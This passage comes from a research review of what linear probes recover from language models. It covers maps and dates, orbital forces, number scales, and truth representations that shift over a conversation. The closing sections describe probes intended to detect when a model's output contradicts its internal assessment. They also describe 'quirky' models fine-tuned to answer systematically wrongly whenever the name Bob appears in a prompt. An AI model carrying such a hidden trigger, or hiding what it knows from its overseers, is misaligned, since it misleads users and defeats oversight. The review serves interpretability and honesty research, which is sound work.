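| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

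Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so most of the information they could recover was already in linear form. The low scores for New York are unsurprising, because text rarely mentions most of the schools and bridges in that dataset.

A linear probe can score well even if the network has no map. If the network only had a separate feature for each country, the probe could weight each feature by that country's average latitude and longitude, which would place every town at the centre of its country. The layout of the countries would then come from the probe's training data rather than the network. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than the town itself. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from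 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has a map in its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

Probes trained on only a few of the main directions of variation in the activations ranked places and dates well, but they needed more directions to predict the actual values well. The network's most prominent features therefore seem to preserve order better than distance.

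Adding a question about a place's location before its name hardly changed the scores, but adding random words lowered them considerably. The information is therefore fairly robust to ordinary prompt changes, although this doesn't show that one probe works unchanged with every prompt.

The most direct evidence that a model uses the dates comes from one neuron in the smallest model, whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Gurnee and Tegmark had the model complete a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. Holding the neuron at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for all three. This shows that the neuron affects predictions about dates, but not that the model uses the whole timeline that the probes recovered.

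### Does word co-occurrence produce the same map?

Nearby places tend to share languages, climates and institutions, so similar words appear around their names. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word embeddings to test how much of the map this explains. A static embedding gives each word a list of numbers based on which other words appear near it, and the list stays the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in each place name and trained the same kind of probe on the result.

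On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model reached 0.87 and 0.78. To find out what the probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for the words with embeddings most similar to those of place names in each direction. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities.

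Part of the language model's advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used static embeddings of Wikipedia articles, which give each place or person a separate list of numbers. These scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items, so Llama-2's advantage almost disappeared for dates but not for places. The comparison favours the static embeddings in one respect, because Llama-2 has to identify each item from its name. The original datasets also came largely from Wikipedia and related sources.

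R² is a poor measure of local accuracy because differences between countries account for about 96 per cent of the variance in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude. A method that places every item at its country's average location therefore scores about 0.96, better than Llama-2, even though it cannot distinguish between towns in the same country. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true coordinates was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12.

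However, the model contains more local geography than these numbers suggest. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations linearly predictable from an item's country and trained new probes on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, which is evidence that the model represents more than country membership. An ordinary probe is trained to reduce error across the whole world, so it may capture differences between countries and miss weaker local information. For dates, the corresponding correlation within centuries was only 0.13.

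The map also doesn't extend well beyond the probe's training data. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, a harder test than leaving out a single country, predictions for it were worse than a constant guess for the language models and for every kind of static embedding. So a single linear rule for converting activations into coordinates doesn't work for the whole world unless the probe has examples from each region. The network could still have an accurate map in a curved or otherwise unfamiliar form.

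*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a form. If the distance between two places mainly determines how often their names appear together, word embeddings should arrange places on a curved sheet. Likewise, historical dates should lie along a curved line, and recurring times such as months around a circle. The paper proves this for word embeddings and finds similar shapes in larger language models. A curved sheet can keep neighbouring places together while distorting longer distances, because a straight line between two points on the sheet is shorter than the path along it.

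A network could therefore acquire an accurate map from word co-occurrence. Barenholtz's results weaken the claim that decoding such a map requires a model that does more than record word associations, but they don't show that the map is false. The evidence supports a representation that keeps the order of places and roughly preserves distances on a large scale, but is much less precise within a country. For dates, it supports little more than sorting people into approximate periods. Researchers still need to establish how much models rely on these maps to answer geography questions, such as which of two towns is further north.

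### From behaviour to physical laws

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2020), Merel and colleagues trained a network to control a simulated rat's body in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and searching a maze. The network's activity reflected the rat's behaviours more than the forces that produced them. This fits the idea that networks represent features scaled to the task, although the network's final layers still had to produce the commands that moved the body. Forces might still have been decodable from the network's activity, even if they accounted for little of it.

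To study forces in a simpler system, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of simulated planets orbiting their suns. The training data contained 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could predict planetary orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them. To find out whether the network had gone beyond a Kepler-like description, Vafa and colleagues retrained it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the size of this force is

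F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The retrained network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered the correct law from its predictions.

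Vafa and colleagues also ran the inductive-bias probe on 100 artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of masses, relative positions and velocities. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones, so its failure went beyond getting one law wrong. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

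The force test is limited because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. Training on orbits therefore does little to make the network distinguish planets by mass, as the theorems on task separation would predict, even though the force depends on mass. This could explain errors in how the predicted force varied with m₁, but not why the formulas failed to follow the inverse square of the distance, which can be inferred from the orbits.

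### Damage from the test itself

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that retraining the network destroyed the information Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but also trained a linear probe on the original network without changing its weights. They tested both methods on 50 sets of orbits whose physical parameters lay outside the training range.

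| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The unchanged network evidently contained information about the force that a linear probe could read, although the probe's average error of 24.5 per cent is far from exact. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced a formula containing 1/r² and a further term, so it recovered only part of Newton's law.

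Internò and colleagues then found that retraining had greatly changed the activations in the deeper layers. Individual neurons tracked speed and distance less closely, but information about mass remained. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. They argue that this narrow dataset did not require the network to preserve its more general physical information.

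Retraining can also overstate what a network encoded beforehand. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted the next state poorly, and the predictions of linear probes on the unchanged networks never had a correlation above about 0.2 with the gas's internal energy. Full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the quantity during the test. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full retraining gave a correlation of 0.81, close to the linear probe's 0.83, so retraining doesn't always seriously distort the result.

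These results undermine the inference that a network lacks information because it fails a retraining test. They do less to challenge Vafa and colleagues' claim about generalisation. A network that readily built on its physical knowledge when learning new tasks would presumably use that knowledge after a little training, rather than erase it. It is also unknown whether the network uses force to predict orbits before retraining. Experimenters could test this by changing the activations that encode force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

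The evidence suggests that the orbit network's code roughly preserves differences in force and that a fixed probe can read it across a range of new physical conditions, but not that the network represents Newton's law exactly.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why Vafa and colleagues' network failed to form a representation of gravitational force. According to Internò and colleagues, the paper finds that transformers can learn Newtonian physics almost perfectly (R² of about 1) after three changes to training. The networks predict continuous coordinates instead of choosing from a list of discrete positions, the experimenters add noise, and each prediction uses only a short stretch of the past. The last change makes sense if the original network relied on the shape of the whole orbit. With a long history, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it, but with only the most recent positions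 it has to compute the planet's acceleration.

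## On what scale do language models represent numbers and other magnitudes?

Numbers in text are a convenient test of efficient coding theory, because researchers know the value of each number and can count how often it occurs. Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, so the theory predicts that models compress large values. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this, and have described the code as logarithmic, linear, a separate code for each digit, or a set of waves. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

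### Logarithms, lines, digits and waves

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave models prompts of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", replacing the letters with random numbers from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They recorded the activations at the last equals sign and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. PCA does not use the values of the numbers.

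They described the spacing along this direction by fitting a constant β, the ratio of each step between neighboring groups to the step before it. On a linear scale, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the steps are equal, so β is 1. The six models had values between 0.54 and 1.33, which means their compression was logarithmic or close to it. The direction hardly kept the numbers in order in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so its β means little.

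The scale looked more linear with partial least squares, which, unlike PCA, is given the true values and looks for a direction that follows them. For Mistral-7B, β rose from 1.05 to about 15, with a large margin of error. Both results can be true of the same model if, for example, a layer contains ln s along one direction and a much weaker copy of s along another. Distances between activations then mostly follow the logarithm, so PCA finds the first direction, but a probe trained to predict s finds the second and recovers s perfectly. PCA therefore identifies the dominant scale, and probes can also detect weaker ones.

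*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) does not contradict the logarithmic finding, despite its title, because "linearly" here means linear in the logarithm of the value. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Mistral models answering addition questions about numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Because the values covered such a wide range, the probes in every experiment predicted the base-2 logarithm of the value instead of the value itself.

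These probes had a high R² at every layer, yet they recovered fewer than half of the numbers to within 1 per cent. Both results are possible because the numbers span about 30 doublings, so a probe with a typical error of 7 per cent would still have an R² above 0.999.

Levy and Geva started from the mistakes that models make. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A noisy scale of values would mostly produce near misses, whereas a code for separate digits can get one digit wrong and leave the rest intact. They therefore trained a probe for each digit d to predict the two numbers

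cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10),

which place the ten digits evenly around a circle, with 9 next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. When a single circle had to hold all 2,000 test values, the success rate was below 1 per cent. This comparison favours the digit code, because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on their circle and neighbouring values only 0.18 degrees apart on theirs. A coarse scale of magnitude could exist in the same activations and still fail the second test.

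Interventions provided some evidence that models use the digit code to produce answers. Levy and Geva moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, so that a model completing "375 + 0 =" should answer 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and a close one about half the time. Edits along a linear scale produced the exact answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues reported success in up to 73 per cent of trials when they added their probe's direction to the activations, but they counted any increase in the model's answer as a success.

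*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared linear, logarithmic, binary and sinusoidal probes on the vectors that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. The models had a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and the probes were tested on numbers left out of their training. The sinusoidal probe, which represents a number n by cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for several periods T, did better than the linear and logarithmic probes in every model. It identified the exact number almost perfectly in most of the models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which does arithmetic well without a clear wave pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the test to numbers in ordinary sentences and reports accurate sinusoidal decoding across the layers of six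 models.

The last two codes overlap, since a wave with period 10 records the final digit. Neither compresses large values, because such a wave separates 991 from 992 as clearly as 1 from 2. A model could therefore have a coarse logarithmic scale for how big a number is and a periodic code for exactly which number it is. Models' judgments of how similar two numbers are suggest a similar mixture. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that these judgments fit a combination of logarithmic distance and string edit distance, which is the number of characters that must change to turn one numeral into the other.

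### A preregistered test of distances

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the disagreement by measuring distances between activations. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Cacioli registered the hypotheses and criteria before collecting data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Cacioli added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after registration. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

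Cacioli placed each of 26 values between 1 and 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged each value's activations over the sentences. For all 325 pairs of values in each layer, Cacioli then compared the distance between the averages with a distance proportional to |s₁ − s₂| (a linear scale) and one proportional to |ln s₁ − ln s₂| (a logarithmic scale). In the layers of Llama with the clearest structure, the rank correlation with the actual distances was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one.

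The logarithmic scale fit best at all 16 of the later layers in both main models, with either of two measures of distance. It also fit best for durations from one second to one year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli acknowledges that rank correlations can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. But a fitted power law s^p had an exponent of only about 0.01 for numbers, and a power law becomes logarithmic as p approaches zero.

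Digit count could produce some of this pattern, since 99 has two digits and 100 has three. The activations did jump where the digit count changed, but digit count explained only 8 to 15 per cent of the variance in the distances, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of the value. Frequency alone didn't explain the pattern either, because 26 nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no comparable gradient.

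These controls don't rule out codes for separate digits. Apart from 15, every test value above 9 ends in zero, so the final digit hardly varied among the larger numbers. Cacioli planned to search for periodic codes only if the simpler scales explained less than 20 per cent of the variance, which never happened. The study shows that a compressed scale dominates the distances between mostly round numbers, but the waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found could also be present.

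### Do training frequencies explain the compression?

To check the efficient coding explanation, Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers up to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of a number s was roughly proportional to s^(−0.77). A logarithmic code is optimal when the frequency is proportional to s^(−1), and Cacioli considers the measured exponent close enough.

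The difference is larger than it looks. The code that makes the fewest discrimination errors follows the cumulative distribution of the inputs, which for this exponent is

F(s) = (s^0.23 − 1)/(1000^0.23 − 1).

This curve gives 18 per cent of its range to the values from 1 to 10, whereas a logarithmic code gives them 33 per cent. The curve is a power law with an exponent of 0.23, and the models' exponent was about 0.01. Codes that minimise lost value or squared error would compress large numbers even less than this curve does. The models therefore compress large numbers more than the theory predicts from these frequencies.

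Cacioli suggests that numbers share the layer with many other features, which might favour stronger compression. Small numbers may also have more distinctive uses in text, so their activations would differ for reasons unrelated to magnitude. The frequencies in OpenWebText may also differ from those in each model's training data. Testing the explanation properly would require training models on text with different distributions of numbers, which Cacioli did not do.

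### From the scale to the answers

If a model compared numbers on a noisy logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on their ratio. Cacioli tested this with questions that mix formats, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. The Weber fraction in the table is the relative difference at which a model reaches a threshold accuracy. Human values for numbers are usually between 0.10 and 0.25.

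| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mixed formats | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy, ordinary digits | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Weber fraction (95% interval) | 0.20 (0.04–0.36) | 0.53 | 0.18 (0.04–1.53) |
| Accuracy, durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
| Accuracy, lengths | 49.7% | 50.0% | not tested |

Of the two registered models, only Llama had a Weber fraction in the human range. Mistral's accuracy followed the absolute difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio, although its activations were as logarithmic as Llama's. Mistral couldn't even compare ordinary digits under this prompt, so its problem seems to lie in how it produces the answer. Qwen's Weber fraction was also in the human range, but the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

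Llama's resemblance to human judgment is also limited. If the Weber fraction is defined at 75 per cent accuracy, a common convention, an observer with a noisy logarithmic scale and a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57 per cent of the time when the larger number exceeded the smaller by 5 per cent, and almost always when it was three times as large. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 per cent between those two ratios, so it depends on the ratio much less steeply than such an observer's would.

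Both main models performed at chance on durations and lengths, even though their activations for these quantities were logarithmic too. The questions mixed units, so a model had to convert units to compare "1 year" with "200 days". Cacioli found that activations for different durations in the same unit were closer together than activations for the same duration in different units. The registered plan required repeating the test in a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli didn't do this. The chance results may therefore reflect a failure to convert units or a problem with the question format.

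*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models don't fully convert units. The researchers asked Qwen3 and Olmo models questions such as whether 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres is longer. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart but fell sharply when they were close.

One way to explain Qwen3-4B's errors in comparing lengths is to predict how strongly it prefers one answer to the other. When the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, their true ratio explained only 2 per cent of the variance in the model's preference. Simple cues about the relative sizes of the numerals and of the units explained 75 per cent. Changing the activations aligned with these cues also shifted the answers. The model seems to weigh the numeral against the unit without placing both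 lengths precisely on one scale.

Language models also have trouble comparing numbers written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation. Yet a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

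This gap doesn't prove that the models had worked out the answer and failed to report it, because a linear probe can make the comparison itself by subtraction if the activations contain the logarithms of the two numbers along separate directions. But in four of the seven models, the probe did much better on close pairs than separate estimates of the two numbers would allow, which suggests that these models compute at least part of the comparison. Training all seven on comparison questions raised their average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent, and rewarding activations from which a probe could read the comparison raised it to 95 per cent.

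Yuchi and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of number works on another without retraining. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both ordinary numerals and scientific notation predicted the logarithm of the value with an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary numerals. The model has a direction that works for both notations, but a probe trained on one can rely on cues that do not carry over to the other. On numbers in real scientific papers, R² was only 0.51 even when the probe was trained on such papers.

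### A probe that had to succeed

To test whether comparisons depend on the logarithmic scale, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm and moved activations along the direction of the probe's weights. The registered version failed its criterion. It used comparisons of ordinary digits, which both models almost always got right with this test's prompts. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with the harder mixed-format questions.

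At layer 5 of Llama, the edit changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, 4.1 times as much as edits along random directions. At layer 23, where distances were most clearly logarithmic, it had only 1.2 times the effect of random edits. (The paper gives two different sizes for the layer 23 effect, 0.001 and 0.011.) The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the edit had 2.9 times the effect of random edits at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22.

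Later layers may have less influence because the model has already extracted the number by then. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the activations at a number's digits strongly affected the answer before layer 14 but hardly affected it after layer 20, where the activations at the prompt's last token mattered instead. The scale could remain at the number's position after the model has finished using it.

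The interventions depend on a direction that the data don't fully determine. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per activation plus a constant. With 26 values, it has to satisfy only 26 equations,

**w** · **a**ᵢ + b = ln sᵢ.

Unless the activations are arranged in an unusual way, infinitely many choices of probe weights fit all the values exactly. The probe would fit just as well with the values shuffled among the numbers. Its R² was therefore 1.0 at every layer and can't be used to determine how the model encodes magnitude or to choose a layer.

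Cacioli recognised the problem and responded by requiring the main direction found by PCA, which doesn't use the values, to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm. Cacioli also tested several layers instead of relying on the probe to select one, and compared each edit with ten random directions.

The PCA check is the most convincing of these. Random directions are a weak control because the averages for 26 numbers can differ along at most 25 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction has, on average, only 0.6 per cent of its squared length in that subspace. Any direction that distinguishes one number from another might therefore beat random ones, whether or not it represents size. A direction fitted to shuffled values would have been a stricter comparison.

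### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) traced a magnitude from the layers that compute it to the decision that uses it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without any information about their length in characters, so to predict a break it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

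The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the activations did not lie on a straight line. A straight scale for 150 counts would need either enormous activations for large counts or steps so small that neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the activations stay about the same length.

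The curve keeps different counts distinct but does not preserve the distances between them. Activations for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this rippling pattern arises naturally when many values have to fit into a few dimensions.

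Precision also declines along the curve. Ten features, each active for a range of counts, together describe the curve well, and their ranges widen as the count grows. This resembles the way brains represent numbers. Efficient coding would also predict it, since every line passes through the small counts but only long lines reach the large ones. However, the model estimates the count by combining the lengths of many tokens, so the ranges could instead widen because errors accumulate along the line. The widening is consistent with both explanations.

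To compare the count with the line width, the model uses attention heads, which score pairs of positions by the dot product of two transformed activations. A two-dimensional simplification shows how this works. Place the count c at angle θc on a circle and the width w at angle θw, where θ is a small constant angle per character. If a head rotates the count by a further angle θε, the dot product is

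cos(θ(w − c − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. The score depends only on the difference between the width and the count, so the same head works for any line width. On a straight scale, the dot product would be proportional to c · w, which has no peak at a particular difference.

The actual heads come close to this. Before the heads transform them, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. The model then represents the remaining characters and the length of the next word at nearly right angles, so a linear boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

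Interventions confirm that the model uses this code. When the researchers replaced the activations for a count of 42 with the average for another count, the predicted line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six main dimensions. Inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose also interfered with the counting mechanism and disrupted the line-break prediction, even when the line stayed the same length. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code.

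### A fixed curve or a scale set by the context?

Most of these experiments can't show whether a model uses one fixed scale or rescales numbers to the range in the current context. Kadlčík and colleagues measured tokens before any context could affect them, so the waves they found must be fixed. Cacioli varied the sentence around each number, and AlQuabeh and colleagues varied how many examples came first, but neither varied the range of the other numbers in the context. Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues put two numbers in each prompt but trained their probes across many prompts, so any shift one number caused in how the model represented the other would have appeared only as error.

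The character-counting study varied the range of counts, because the line width sets the highest possible count. A linear probe recovered the count accurately across widths, and the attention heads found the number of characters remaining. Neither would be possible if the model encoded only the fraction of the line already filled. The model's early code for the count is therefore mostly absolute, although some of its features depend on line width. The model uses this code to compute a later one for the characters remaining, which gives the position relative to the end of the line.

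Instructions can also change the scale that a model's answers follow. *The Other Mind* (2025) compares how models judge the similarity of numerals described either as numbers or as years. For numbers, the judgments of larger models roughly followed the logarithm of the value. For years, they followed the logarithm of the distance from a reference point near 2025. On that scale, 1600 and 1700 are much closer together than 2000 and 2020. The reference point seems to come from the idea of a year rather than from the range of years in the prompt. The judgments don't show whether the instruction changes the activations for a numeral such as 1700 or only how later layers use them.

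## Do a language model's representations of truth stay fixed across contexts?

Context can stretch or shift the scale on which a network encodes a magnitude. A simple statement is either true or false, so context can only swap the network's representations of true and false or make them harder to tell apart. Researchers look for these changes with truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

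A truth probe is appealing because it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) notes that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't examine its activations, and only has to produce an answer that fits its training. If the activations contain a separate assessment of whether a statement is true, a probe could reveal when the output contradicts it. This would be most useful for questions whose answers people can't check.

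### Early truth probes and an objection

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of contradictory inputs, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". If **x**⁺ and **x**⁻ are the activations for the two and p is the probability that the probe assigns, training minimises the average of

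[1 − p(**x**⁺) − p(**x**⁻)]² + min{p(**x**⁺), p(**x**⁻)}².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. But nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a probe that gave 1 to every answer a flat-earther would accept and 0 to the rest would also have a loss of zero.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements labelled true or false. Their simplest probe takes the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Moving activations along this direction made a model more likely to classify a false statement as true. They concluded that sufficiently large models compute whether simple statements are true and represent this linearly.

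Levinstein and Herrmann tested how well truth probes generalise, using Azaria and Mitchell's method on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes responded to it, but only partly. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60 per cent.

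Later probes handle negation better because researchers train them on both affirmative and negated statements. But a probe may still track something that only correlates with truth in its training data, such as how widely people believe a statement or how likely it is to appear in text.

### When should context change the answer?

A model's representation of truth should depend partly on context, because whether "The children are wet" is true of a picture depends on what the text has already established about the picture. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences before such statements. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to relevant sentences, but irrelevant ones often changed their output too. Moving an earlier sentence's activations along the truth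 direction also influenced where a later, related sentence fell along it, which suggests that models use the direction to carry information from one sentence to the next.

Training on text can lead a model's representation of truth to vary with context. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the tokens that followed. A feature learned for this purpose indicates whether to expect true or false claims next, and a conversation can change that expectation even when the facts stay the same.

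### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions whose answers should not depend on context, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question once with each answer, recorded the activations at the answer, and trained a linear probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

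To track changes over a conversation, they used a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the incorrect one. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall. A context that raised or lowered both scores equally would leave the margin unchanged, so a negative margin indicates that the two answers have swapped places.

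In the first test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of the real answer to every question. This instruction greatly reduced the margin, and two example questions with reversed answers made it negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, showed the same pattern with more noise.

The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. That answer is nearly always correct in an ordinary conversation but incorrect on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both settings, always labelling the factually correct answer as correct. A single linear probe could fit both settings, so the activations still distinguished correct from incorrect answers even when the model was giving reversed answers.

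### Conversations that reverse the retrained probe

Lampinen and colleagues then inserted two existing conversations into the model's context, as if it had taken part in them. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The retrained probe still worked for general facts, but its classifications reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The table shows how often the model itself favoured the correct answer.

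| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The model's answers on each topic moved in the same direction as the probe. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "correct" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. A similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself had much the same effect, so that result doesn't depend on a borrowed script.

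In another conversation, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's output switched back and forth as the turns in Gemma's context alternated between them. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, brought the margin most of the way back, but not above zero. The same exchange unexpectedly reduced the margin for general facts, though the model still answered about 95 per cent of them correctly.

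Stories changed the representations far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun had almost no effect, while one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had more. False claims in the context are therefore not enough to produce the reversal. The reversal also seems to get stronger with model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, although the smallest model may just be worse at using a long context.

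CCS was no more reliable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that correctly classified at least 90 per cent of general facts when no text came before them. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance, sometimes even on general facts.

The researchers also pushed the model's activations along a direction taken from the activations just before the answer. With no earlier text, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". The same push made "yes" less likely after the chakras conversation but more likely after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not have the same effect in another.

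### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found a much more stable representation of truth. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

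The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. Testing on Bob's prompts distinguishes these possibilities because the two answers can differ there. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards.

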